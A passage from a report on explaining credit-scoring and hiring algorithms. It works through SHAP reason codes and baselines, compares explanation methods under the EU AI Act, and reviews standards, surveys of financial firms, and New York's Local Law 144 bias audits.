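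If a supplier charges for every score, the cost of explaining a decision is easy to overlook. Software that estimates SHAP values or searches for counterfactuals may run the model hundreds or thousands of times for one applicant, so explaining a refusal could cost far more than making the decision.

Two international standards from 2025 can help a buyer write these terms. ISO/IEC 12792 is a transparency taxonomy, a common vocabulary for information about an AI system. It defines the items of information and their relevance to different stakeholders, according to *Information technology* (2025), a notice from DIN, the German standards institute. The bank could use the taxonomy as a checklist for the supplier's documents. ISO/IEC TS 6254 covers the objectives of explainability and the approaches to it, which helps a buyer specify the kind of explanation it wants. Neither standard specifies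 how good an explanation has to be for a refused applicant.

### A readable model or a post-hoc method

An organisation that builds its own model, or can choose between suppliers, has to decide whether it needs a black box at all.

Rudin's main argument against black boxes is that a post-hoc explanation can't be completely faithful to the model. If it matched the model in every case, the organisation could use the explanation instead. She also disputes that complex models are generally more accurate on tables of meaningful facts, such as payment histories. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to assess whether defendants will reoffend, which may use more than 130 factors. A short list of rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as accurately.

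Readable models also let experts find and correct dangerous errors. Caruana and colleagues (2015) predicted which pneumonia patients would die, using a model that adds up a separate curve for each input and for some pairs of inputs. It did slightly better than a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. Doctors could see from the curves that the model predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. These patients had survived more often in the data because hospitals gave them intensive care, so a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home could have killed people. Doctors could correct the curve, but correcting such an error in a neural network is much harder.

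The evidence from lending is less favourable to readable models. Lessmann and colleagues (2015) compared 41 prediction methods on eight sets of credit data. Random forests and combinations of several models predicted default significantly better than logistic regression, the traditional basis for scorecards. The gains were modest, but even a small gain matters to a bank with a million borrowers. It also matters to applicants, because a less accurate model refuses more people who would have repaid. However, logistic regression is only one kind of readable model, and a better one might have closed the gap.

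For images and free text, readable models usually perform worse than complex ones. A model with a simple form isn't always readable in practice either, since few loan officers could make sense of a scorecard with 200 entries.

These results don't measure how much accuracy a bank would lose on its own applicants by using a readable model, but the bank can measure this by training both kinds of model on the same data and comparing them on later loans. If the gap is negligible, the readable model is the better choice for a loan decision, because its explanations are exact and several of the steps below become unnecessary. If the gap is large, the bank has a reason to accept post-hoc explanations and the work of testing them. An organisation that buys its model can ask the supplier for the same comparison.

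A lender can also compromise by constraining a complex model so that an extra missed payment never raises anyone's score. This prevents some reasons that would be absurd to put in a letter, but it doesn't make the model readable.

### Turning SHAP values into reason codes

Suppose the bank keeps its complex model and uses SHAP. The values are only numbers, and the applicant needs reasons.

The bank first chooses a baseline, which is the group it will compare the applicant with. In the earlier example, the baseline was all applicants, whose average prediction was 0.80. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a bank that uses a credit-scoring system may compare the applicant with all applicants or with those who scored at or just above the pass mark. It may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results.

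The bank then groups related inputs and adds up their SHAP values. Suppose another version of the model used three inputs for payment problems: the number of missed payments, the time since the last one and the largest amount overdue. Their SHAP values might be −0.04, −0.04 and −0.03. Each would rank below short credit history, at −0.06, but their total of −0.11 would put payment problems back in first place.

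Grouping can also hide a reason. If the bank combined income with debt relative to income in one group called "affordability", the +0.03 and −0.04 would nearly cancel out, and debt would disappear from the letter. A sensible rule is to group only inputs that measure the same thing, and to choose the groups before looking at anyone's results.

Next, the bank drops the inputs that helped the applicant and ranks the rest from most to least harmful. It needs a cutoff for ignoring small contributions, since a model with 87 inputs will produce dozens of tiny negative values. The commentary doesn't set a cutoff, so the bank has to be able to defend the one it chooses.

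Finally, the bank gives each group a phrase. Some inputs need more than one phrase, because an applicant can have too few credit accounts or too many. The phrase also has to be true of the applicant, so "insufficient income" would be wrong in the loan example, where income raised the score. If the accurate phrase sounds indefensible, such as "applied at two in the morning", the bank should fix the model rather than reword the phrase.

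### How the baseline changes the reasons

Suppose the bank instead compares the applicant with a typical approved applicant, who has no missed payments, debt payments of 20% of income, a credit history of about seven years and a slightly lower income than the applicant. That person's predicted chance of repayment is 0.83.

The effects of missed payments and debt depend on each other, so the calculation needs the score for every combination of the two. With the applicant's own credit history and income, the scores are:

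| | Debt at 20% of income | Debt at 40% of income |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payments | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Three missed payments | 0.76 | 0.62 |

Heavier debt doesn't change the model's output for someone with no missed payments, but lowers it by 0.14 for someone with three. The average of these two effects is −0.07, which is the SHAP value for debt. Missed payments lower the output by 0.02 at the lower debt and by 0.16 at the higher debt, so their SHAP value is −0.09. Credit history and income don't interact with other features in this model, so the SHAP value of each is the difference it makes to the output.

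| Input | Compared with all applicants | Compared with a typical approved applicant | Phrase for the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0.83 | |
| Missed payments | −0.11 | −0.09 | Three missed payments in the past two years |
| Short credit history | −0.06 | −0.06 | Credit history of only 14 months |
| Debt relative to income | −0.04 | −0.07 | Debt payments high relative to income |
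| Income | +0.03 | +0.01 | None, because income helped |
| Applicant's score | 0.62 | 0.62 | |

Under the second baseline, debt moves from third place to second. A letter with only two reasons would then list debt instead of credit history, even though the applicant, model and score are the same.

Both rankings are correct answers to different questions. The comparison with all applicants explains why the score is below average. The comparison with an approved applicant is closer to what a refused person wants to know, and here it also points to the debt, which they could reduce. However, a single "typical" applicant is an arbitrary choice, so a lender would do better to average the results over many approved applicants.

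A bank that switched baselines from case to case could choose whichever reasons suited it, so it should set one baseline in advance and record it. Here the bank could also avoid the problem by giving all three reasons, which is within the commentary's suggested limit of four.

### Scoring explanation methods against the AI Act

SHAP is one of many explanation methods. Sovrano and colleagues tried to work out which ones best suit each explanation duty in the AI Act. They took ten methods that work on any model and appeared in at least ten of 30 recent surveys, and rated each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties.

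Three of the properties concern faithfulness: whether an explanation names only inputs that mattered, whether it names all of them, and whether it covers the model's whole rationale. Two concern robustness: whether similar cases get similar explanations, and how hard the explanations are to manipulate. The last two concern complexity: how short the explanation is and how much detail it gives.

One co-author, a lawyer, then decided which properties each article requires. Under Article 86, an explanation must name the right inputs, leave none out, and be stable and short. Resistance to manipulation gets half weight, while covering the whole rationale and giving fine detail get none. Methods that can't explain individual decisions are excluded.

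The score is calculated by averaging a method's ratings for each property, dividing each average by 5, and then averaging the results. For Article 86, SHAP's two ratings of 5 for faithfulness give 1.00, its two ratings of 4 for robustness give 0.80 and its rating of 3 for brevity gives 0.60, so its overall score is 0.80. The table shows the scores for six methods, calculated in the same way from their published ratings.

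| Method | What it produces | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Article 86 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | A contribution for each input | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | A short if-then rule | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP | A set of rules chosen with the help of SHAP | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| CEM | The few facts whose presence or absence decides the result | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
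| DiCE | Several different counterfactuals | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | A simple model fitted around one case | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP also ranks first for the instructions and oversight duties in Articles 13 and 14 (0.84) and for the technical documentation in Article 11 (0.76). RuleSHAP is tied for third place under Article 86, although the paper lists no other method there.

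The ratings are less precise than their decimals make them look. Sovrano and colleagues ran no experiments on models or people to produce them. They started with estimates from ChatGPT, then changed every one after checking the literature. They say the scores are not proof of compliance.

The researchers tested whether the rankings depended on the weight given to each legal requirement, and found that moderate changes made no difference. They did not vary the ratings, which are the weaker part. If SHAP's two ratings for faithfulness were 3 instead of 5, its Article 86 score would fall to 0.67, just behind Anchors. The top ratings assume exact SHAP values, and the researchers accept that approximations can be less faithful. Theorems on attribution methods are another reason to doubt a perfect rating.

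The legal judgements are open to dispute too. Hospes and colleagues think that Article 86 entitles people to every factor and its weight, which is hard to reconcile with ignoring completeness. SHAP would still rank first, with a score of 0.76, if completeness were added as a full requirement, so this disagreement matters less than the ratings.

CEM and DiCE, like Anchors, got the lowest possible rating for stability because their results can change from one run to the next. This means two applicants with identical records could receive different advice on how to get a loan. A bank that uses counterfactuals should use the same random starting point for every run and store the result.

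### Testing the explanations

A bank that tests whether its model predicts repayment should separately test whether its reasons are right. Some checks are cheap:

- Run the explanation twice for the same applicant and see whether the main reasons stay the same.
- Change something trivial, such as one euro of income, and check again.
- Replace the inputs named in the letter with baseline values and see whether the score rises by more than it does for inputs the letter left out.
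- Run the method on a scorecard, whose true reasons anyone can work out, and compare.

The third check needs some care when inputs interact, as missed payments and debt do in the loan example. Replacing each input separately and then both together gives a fuller account of their effects.

Explanations can also get worse after launch, when new kinds of applicants arrive or the supplier updates the model. *TRACE* (Pathak, 2026) proposes monitoring the share of decisions that an organisation can't explain to a set standard. It describes a fraud detection system that handled 50,000 transactions a day with 98.46% accuracy. By the day of an audit, the organisation couldn't explain 23% of the system's decisions to that standard, including 62% of those in the category with the highest regulatory risk.

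The idea is sensible, but the evidence comes from one unnamed system. The measure is also flawed because part of it rises when the SHAP and LIME rankings agree, and two methods can agree and both be wrong. When they disagree, LIME may be at fault, since Sovrano and colleagues rated it lowest for stability. Pathak's 23% is therefore the share of suspicious cases, not of false explanations. Splitting the figure by type of decision is worth copying because an average can hide a problem that affects only refusals.

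### Writing for each reader and keeping the records

The organisation then has to explain the same calculation to different readers. Sovrano and colleagues suggest showing users simple rules or small decision trees and keeping the SHAP results in the technical file. In the loan example, the officer would see the three reasons and a warning that debt and missed payments reinforce each other. The applicant would get a letter in plain language, and the regulator could ask for the full table, the baseline and the test results.

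With this layering, the simple version may contradict the technical one. A rule such as "refuse applicants with two or more missed payments" would be easy to read but wrong for this model, which approves an applicant with three missed payments if their debt is low enough. The bank should check each simplified version against the model's decisions, and record what that version leaves out and why.

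The records should let the bank reproduce the explanation without running the calculation again. For each decision, it would store the inputs, the score, the cut-off, the model version, the baseline, the SHAP values, the text of the letter and any changes the loan officer made. The automatic logs that the AI Act requires may contain only some of this. For example, a log with only a score and a timestamp would show that the system ran, but not why it produced that score.

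When an applicant asks for an explanation, staff first identify which laws apply and what the deadline is. They retrieve the stored record, confirm with the officer how much the score counted in the decision, and check the personal data for mistakes. If they find a mistake, the bank should correct the record and decide again. It should also report the mistake to the people who maintain the model, since it may have affected other applicants.

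### Where the European standards stand

Organisations rely on their own judgement for much of this procedure, though harmonised standards should eventually reduce that reliance. A provider that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the matching requirements of the AI Act. The European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards in May 2023, and its requests include the items on logging, transparency and human oversight listed in its *General FAQ*.

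The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. By that update, they had published one harmonised standard, EN 18286, on quality management for providers. On 19 October, the Commission announced that the standard had been cited in the Official Journal, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), a report on the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es. The standard covers how a provider organises its work, so it doesn't settle how to explain a loan refusal.

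The three standards that matter most for explanations are parts of one draft, prEN 18229. The table combines notices from the standards bodies with *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a list from Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official quality portal.

| Subject | European draft | Stage in 2026 | Related international standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Out for comment from May | ISO/IEC 24970, in final draft in June |
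| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In development | ISO/IEC 12792, published in 2025 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | Out for comment from August to October | ISO/IEC 42105, in development |

The international standards do not give a presumption of compliance by themselves. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) describes the two logging standards as having separate roles, with the technical foundations set at the international level.

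Deployers will benefit only indirectly. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the transparency draft as primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) says the same of the oversight draft. A bank that builds its own model could follow the drafts directly. A bank that buys one could require its supplier to follow them, which should improve the documents it receives, but it would still have to work out for itself what Article 86 requires.

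To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that delayed AI standards could skip the formal vote if the comment stage went well. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), when the vote is skipped, the drafters will deal with comments in the next version, so the first edition of a standard may contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out. Outsiders also have trouble following the work, and on 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for a more open process.

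### What the Commission's guidelines cover

The Commission's guidelines are not much further along. Its draft guidelines on classification run to 167 pages, but Hogan Lovells (2026) notes that separate guidelines on the duties of providers and deployers are still to come. According to EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the Commission planned to issue these in 2026, along with guidelines on the high-risk requirements and a template for the fundamental rights impact assessment. None of these appears to have come out by early December.

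The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), published in July, concern Article 50, which covers matters such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot or looking at AI-generated images. The title could mislead a bank's compliance team, because a bank could follow the guidelines fully and still not know how to explain a score of 0.62.

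## What organisations say they do

Some of the most detailed figures on how firms use explanation methods come from Britain. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, have surveyed the industry four times since 2019. They published the latest results in the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* on 26 October 2026.

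### British firms and their suppliers

The table compares figures for 2024 with those in DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), a news report on the latest survey.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that responded | 118 | 196, of which 105 completed the full survey |
| Firms that use AI | 75% | 86% |
| Share of AI systems that come mainly from third parties | 33% | 39% |
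| The same share among systems that firms rate as highly material | 35% | 53% |

The regulators caution against comparing the surveys directly, because different firms answered and the scope changed. In the 2026 survey, outside companies supplied more than half of the systems that firms consider most important.

In the previous edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 81% of firms that used AI said they applied some kind of explainability method. The most popular were feature importance, a general ranking of which inputs matter (72%), and SHAP (64%). More than half of firms used three or more methods.

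These are percentages of firms, not of systems. The median firm reported nine uses of AI, and the median large UK bank reported 39. A bank that runs SHAP on one credit model and explains none of its other 38 systems still counts towards the 81%.

Of the firms that used AI or planned to, 46% said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, and 34% said they understood them completely. Firms attributed their partial understanding mostly to third-party models, which they understood less well than their own. Many firms must therefore be running explanation methods on systems they don't fully understand.

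In the 2026 survey, only 24% of firms said they had a deep understanding of their third-party systems, and 81% relied mainly on their suppliers' assurances, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report. The earlier figure of 34% isn't directly comparable with the 24%, because that question also covered systems that firms had built themselves. When asked what holds back their use of third-party AI, 34% of respondents cited limited transparency. In 2025, about 140 firms told the FCA that it was a "challenge" to judge whether suppliers' use of AI fitted the firms' own risk rules, according to MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026).

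In the 2024 figures, third parties supplied 65% of the AI systems in financial firms' human resources departments, the highest share of any business area. A bank may therefore know more about why its own credit model refused a borrower than about why a purchased tool ranked a job applicant last.

Written policies are much more common than the work needed to carry them out. In 2026, 94% of the firms that completed the full survey had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems. EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* describes a survey of 300 bank executives in 31 countries by the research firm FT Longitude in June and July 2026. Only 18% said their banks had fully working governance processes for AI models, and 63% would consider less transparent AI if it performed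 better. SAS and Microsoft, which both sell AI to banks, sponsored the research. The survey suggests that many banks had a lot left to do about 17 months before the EU AI Act's rules for credit scoring apply, although it didn't test readiness for the Act.

### Who receives the explanations

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about fifty people at roughly thirty organisations. About twenty were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. The other thirty or so described how organisations had used them.

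Most explanations went to the engineers who trained the models, who used them for debugging. Engineers received the explanations in five of the paper's eight examples, and loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators received them in the other three. None went to the person affected. Even the counterfactual explanations for a model about access to Medicare, the American public health insurance scheme for older people, went to engineers.

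The interviewees gave several reasons for keeping explanations inside the organisation. Explanations often contradicted what experts in the field believed, sometimes because the model had learned a pattern with no causal basis. Some methods were too slow to run while a customer waited, and some could leak private data. In some organisations, executives promoted explainability and it became a formality.

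Later studies show that more of the staff who work with models receive explanations. In *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector*, Kuiper, van den Berg and colleagues (2021) spoke to 21 employees of three large Dutch banks and two supervisory authorities. At one bank, investigators who checked suspicious payments saw the SHAP results for each flagged case. Another system showed mortgage staff a traffic-light colour for each loan, but the bank withheld the details so that staff couldn't game it. That would be hard to reconcile with the AI Act's requirement that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to interpret its output.

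Between April and November 2025, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur interviewed twenty people who work in or for finance (*Trade-offs in Financial AI*, 2026). One had shown SHAP plots to a business team, which couldn't follow them because it was used to regression coefficients, the fixed weights of a simpler model. The interviewee then sorted the model's patterns by hand into categories such as "linear" and "inverse". Another used language models to put SHAP values into words. A third warned that such explanations may have little to do with the model's actual input, and recommended constant manual checks.

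None of this shows that affected people now receive better explanations. The Dutch banks used their systems' explanations only internally, although one thought it could technically explain its credit model to customers. Evite and colleagues interviewed finance professionals, so their study can't show what customers receive. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), an interview study of engineers who build news recommendation systems, still cites Bhatt and colleagues' older finding that engineers mainly use explanation tools for debugging. It also cites other research reporting that data scientists often over-trust and misuse these tools.

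Organisations may be explaining more than the interviews suggest. American lenders have to send letters giving reasons for refusals, whether or not their engineers think of this as "explainability". Bhatt and colleagues mainly interviewed engineers, researchers and executives, who may not know what is in those letters.

### The reasons practitioners give

For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed ten people in industry and five at universities between December 2023 and September 2024. Asked why they explain models that process text, seven mentioned trust or confidence, four mentioned debugging, and only one mentioned complying with regulations. These answers hardly support the claim in the paper's discussion that industry and academia both see explainability as essential for meeting regulatory requirements.

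Evite and colleagues got very different results when they asked participants to rank accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed. Participants generally treated accuracy and compliance as requirements a system must meet before anyone discusses the rest. One said explainability was "for the regulator mostly". A consultant who certifies AI systems said a financial firm would not get approval without it.

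The samples differ, since Evite and colleagues interviewed only people from finance, mostly in Europe. The wording of the questions probably matters too. Evite and colleagues listed compliance as an option, which prompts people to talk about it, while Dhaini and colleagues left people to bring it up themselves. Some of the finance professionals ranked compliance low because they took it for granted, and people who think that way may well leave it out when asked an open question about motives. One in fifteen is therefore probably too low an estimate of the law's influence, and the finance interviews may exaggerate it.

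When financial firms mention outside pressure, it tends to come from supervisors. The data scientists in Bhatt and colleagues' study wanted explanations partly to get models through the internal audits that bank regulators expected. One company also wanted them to answer customer complaints, and another to give customers reasons for its underwriting decisions. In Britain, the Bank of England's supervisory arm has held sessions with chief risk officers on explainability and other subjects, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026). RegAlert's *Summary of AI Roundtables* (2026) reports that cautious risk departments and traditional model validation were slowing firms' use of AI.

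This is to be expected, since a supervisor, unlike a refused applicant, can delay a model for years. It also means a bank may design its explanations for readers who understand statistics.

### Whether credit is different

Kuiper and colleagues offer the most useful comparison, because they looked at three uses of AI in the same small group of banks.

Rules were strictest for the models that banks use to calculate how much capital to hold against possible loan losses. One supervisor said a bank must run a new model alongside the old one for at least three years before approval, and should expect approval of a new AI method to take at least eighteen months. Banks kept to logistic regression, and one such model had only 10 to 15 inputs. The interviewees thought more advanced AI might perform better, but were reluctant to go through the approval process.

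One supervisor accepted any type of model for detecting money laundering, as long as the bank could properly explain it. Banks used more complex models for this task and gave investigators the main reasons for each alert. One bank said the new models produced fewer false alarms and missed fewer suspicious payments.

The strictest rules led to the least use of explanation methods, because the banks chose models that hardly needed them. A survey of SHAP use would make the money-laundering team look more committed to interpretability than the team with the readable model. Regulation may not be the only cause, since complex models seem to offer larger gains in detecting money laundering. The capital rules also protect the bank against insolvency, so they are weak evidence about the effects of a duty to applicants.

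For consumer loans, Dutch lending standards limit how much a person can borrow given their finances, and most refusals resulted from these limits. In those cases, the bank could cite the limit without explaining a model.

Evite and colleagues' interviews also suggest that regulation affects model choice. Two participants said that European banking authorities do not allow black-box models in decision-making, but the Dutch supervisors told Kuiper and colleagues that they did not, in principle, restrict the type of model. These accounts may be compatible, because a requirement to trace and reproduce results can rule out a model even if no rule explicitly bans it. Banks may also be more cautious than they need to be. Kuiper and colleagues describe banks holding back until they know what supervisors will accept, while supervisors wait to see what banks build.

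Two participants described work outside Europe. One had worked on a credit model in Asia that used unusual data, such as how often people logged in to the bank's app, and the bank's credit card customer base grew by 40%. The other, who called the local regulatory regime weak, was seldom asked how models work ("I don't really get the questions"). These are single accounts, but they fit the idea that banks explain more when someone asks.

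People also demand explanations in fields other than credit. Explainability was a main requirement for seven of the fifteen people Dhaini and colleagues interviewed, including some working on finance, medicine and matching CVs to jobs. In the medical project, users wanted to see which features the model relied on. The engineer working on CV matching gave debugging as the motive.

Hospitals, like banks, often depend on suppliers. Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 American hospitals and found that 65% used predictive models, mostly from the supplier of their electronic records. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had checked accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked for bias. These checks test whether a model works locally, but not whether a doctor can tell why it raised an alarm.

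Veale, Van Kleek and Binns (2018) interviewed 27 people who worked on machine learning for public bodies in five countries. They found that research on transparent models did not match the constraints these organisations worked under. The study came before most of the laws discussed here.

On balance, regulation seems to change which models banks use for credit. The interviews provide much less evidence about whether it improves what borrowers are told. Comparing American lenders with American employers would be a better test, because only the lenders have had to give reasons for their decisions since the 1970s, but none of these studies does this.

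### How legal and technical staff read the same duty

Kuiper and colleagues gave banks and supervisors a list of ten kinds of information about an AI system and asked which ones mattered to supervisors. The supervisors said all ten mattered for every use. For consumer credit, one bank left out four, including the reasons for a particular outcome and the system's accuracy. The other bank agreed with the supervisors on everything.

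The researchers concluded that supervisors want an explanation of the whole system, including who is responsible for it and how the organisation built it, while banks tend to think only of the model. In the loan example, an engineer might produce the SHAP values for the score of 0.62 and consider the explanation complete. A supervisor would also ask who chose the cut-off of 0.75 and who checks the data on missed payments. The researchers admit that the bank employees may have known less about the law. The study also covered few banks, and two of them disagreed about consumer credit, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

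In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) used a questionnaire and interviews to ask legal experts what explanations the GDPR requires. The experts looked at explanations of a credit decision and found them hard to understand and lacking in information.

The engineers whom Dhaini and colleagues interviewed struggled to work out what laws such as the AI Act require of them, and wanted precise specifications. Eleven of the fifteen interviewees also said that their current explanation methods did not meet their goals. Suppliers may have different concerns. The law firm Burges Salmon reports in *An eye on AI in financial services*, its summary of a global survey, that regulators, financial firms and vendors have distinctly different views of the key risks.

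Most of this evidence compares people in different organisations. These studies didn't compare how a bank's own lawyers and engineers interpret the same legal requirement, though it would be reasonable to expect a similar gap between them.

### What "we use SHAP" leaves out

The people who answer these questions are not typical. Organisations that have never thought about explanations have little reason to volunteer for an interview about them. Dhaini and colleagues contacted 94 experts, but only 14 agreed to take part, and one more joined through a referral. Evite and colleagues recruited through their own network and social media. Most of the organisations that described their use of explanations to Bhatt and colleagues belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that promotes good practice.

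The regulators who run the British surveys also supervise the firms that answer them. The published results are anonymous, but few firms would want to tell their supervisor that they don't understand their own systems. That makes the 46% who admitted to only partial understanding more believable than the 34% who claimed complete understanding, which each firm could define for itself.

Even an honest answer about which methods an organisation uses reveals little about its decisions. The bank in the loan example could truthfully say that it uses SHAP if a validator ran it once before launch, or if the software computes it for every applicant and nobody looks at the result. It could give the same answer whether it sent each refused applicant the detailed letter described earlier or one saying only that the application did not meet its lending criteria. To tell these cases apart, someone would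 have to compare the letters with the model's calculations.

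## What audits and public records show

Outsiders can rarely compare an organisation's explanations with its model, but they can check whether it has published or sent what the law requires. Researchers have checked this in detail for New York City's Local Law 144, which covers automated tools for hiring and promotion.

### What New York employers must publish

The city passed the law in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. No other jurisdiction had yet required bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it every year, post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The notice must list the qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses and explain how to request a different selection process, although the employer usually doesn't have to provide one. Penalties range from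 $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

The audit compares results by sex, race and ethnicity. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that assesses 100 men and 100 women, and advances 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. Dividing the women's rate by the highest rate gives an "impact ratio" of 0.8. If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median.

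US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 makes employers publish the ratio but sets no minimum.

This duty requires transparency but not explanation. An auditor can calculate the ratio from a list of candidates and results without knowing how the tool works, and a rejected candidate learns nothing about their own case. Weak interpretability methods are therefore unlikely to be the cause if employers fail to comply.

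### A search of 391 employers

In late 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for these audits and notices as job seekers would. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, checking its website and its pages on two job sites (Wright et al., 2024, *Null Compliance*).

| Employers | Number searched | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
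| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. The students found the search frustrating because employers put the documents in different places, such as the page footer or a list of careers questions, often among other legal notices.

The sample wasn't typical of the city's employers. Most of it came from companies that had hired Cornell graduates, so it leaned towards professional jobs. The researchers also added employers whose audits they had already found in a pilot study, which probably raised the count. However, the students didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants.

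A missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. The employer may not use such a tool, or may have concluded that the law doesn't cover the one it uses. It may have posted the audit where nobody could find it, or had one done and kept the results private. Some of these possibilities are lawful and others are not, and an outsider can't tell which applies. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Nobody knows how many employers the law covered, so the 5% of employers with a published audit is not a compliance rate.

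The consumer organisation Consumer Reports emailed the employers to check for documents the students had missed. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them, two supplied audits, and one said it used tools covered by the law elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York.

That last reply suggests the law had some effect that a count of audits wouldn't show. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also reported that some employers had stopped using the tools even though the city wasn't enforcing the law. It is unclear whether this helped candidates, because employers don't have to publish the same ratios for human recruiters.

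### How an employer decides that its tool isn't covered

New York City's AI hiring law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces a person's judgement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's rules recognise three ways this can happen: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way.

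Suppose two companies buy the same software for scoring CVs. The first gives the score 40% of the weight in its decisions, and an interview and a written test 30% each. The law applies because the score outweighs each of the other criteria. The second company gives the score and the interview 35% each and the test 30%. The score doesn't outweigh the interview, so the company can conclude that it owes candidates neither an audit nor a notice, and the candidates can't see the weights.

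The formal weights may not match what recruiters do. If the second company interviews only candidates with high scores, the score alone determines who is rejected at that stage, and the law probably applies after all. But the company itself judges whether the law applies, and has to defend that judgement only if the city investigates.

Employers also have a reason to decide that they aren't covered, because an audit with a low impact ratio could become evidence in a discrimination case. Wright and colleagues calculate that the maximum fine for one continuing violation is $547,500 a year, and that a federal case could cost much more. They observed one employer that had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8, though it may have stopped using the tool. In a companion study, several auditors said that some clients had paid for audits of covered tools and then declined to publish them.

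Wright and colleagues would close this gap by covering any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. Illinois's draft rules would similarly require employers to give notice when AI influences or facilitates an employment decision, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Connecticut's new law, which applies from October 2027, requires notices instead of audits. It covers only tools whose output is a "substantial factor" in the decision, so employers will still have to judge how much the output counted.

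The EU AI Act's exemptions also rest on a company's own judgement, but there the provider has to document its reasons.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues, some of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, which covered about 2% of the 500 largest US companies. According to an industry report, over 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, but much of that software may fall outside the law.

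Wright and colleagues found only nine ratios below 0.8 among 386. In the later and larger collection, 53% of audits contained at least one such ratio. The first figure counts ratios and the second counts audits, each of which can report dozens of ratios. The second is more useful to a candidate who wants to know whether a tool has a problem with any group.

Even the good ratios are unreliable, because many candidates don't state their sex or race. In the audits that Gerchick and colleagues analysed, 83% lacked this information for some candidates. They calculated how far a group's selection rate could move if everyone with missing data belonged to that group:

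selected ÷ (applied + missing) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + missing) ÷ (applied + missing)

In the earlier example, 40 of 100 women advanced. If another 50 candidates had not stated their sex, the women's true selection rate could be between 0.27 (40 ÷ 150) and 0.60 (90 ÷ 150). With the men's rate held at 0.5, the impact ratio could be between 0.53 and 1.2.

On this calculation, 70% of the published ratios could fall below 0.8. The researchers accept that this is a worst case, because the missing candidates are unlikely to all come from one group. When they assumed that the missing candidates had the same mix of groups as the rest, the figure fell to 28%.

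Some audits contain even less information about real candidates. The law allows auditors to use test data if there are too few real cases, and 16% of the reports included such data. One test dataset contained scores from a random number generator. Employers can also pool their data with those of other companies that use the same tool, so a company may post an audit that includes few or none of its own candidates. These practices mostly follow the rules, so stricter enforcement alone wouldn't fix them.

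Old audits are also hard to check. Some employers overwrote each audit by posting the next one at the same web address, and the city keeps no central collection. The researchers found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In June 2025, its then commissioner told the city council that the agency had no expertise in AI and had received no extra resources to enforce it (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She said the agency had not received a significant number of complaints and would continue with an "education-first approach".

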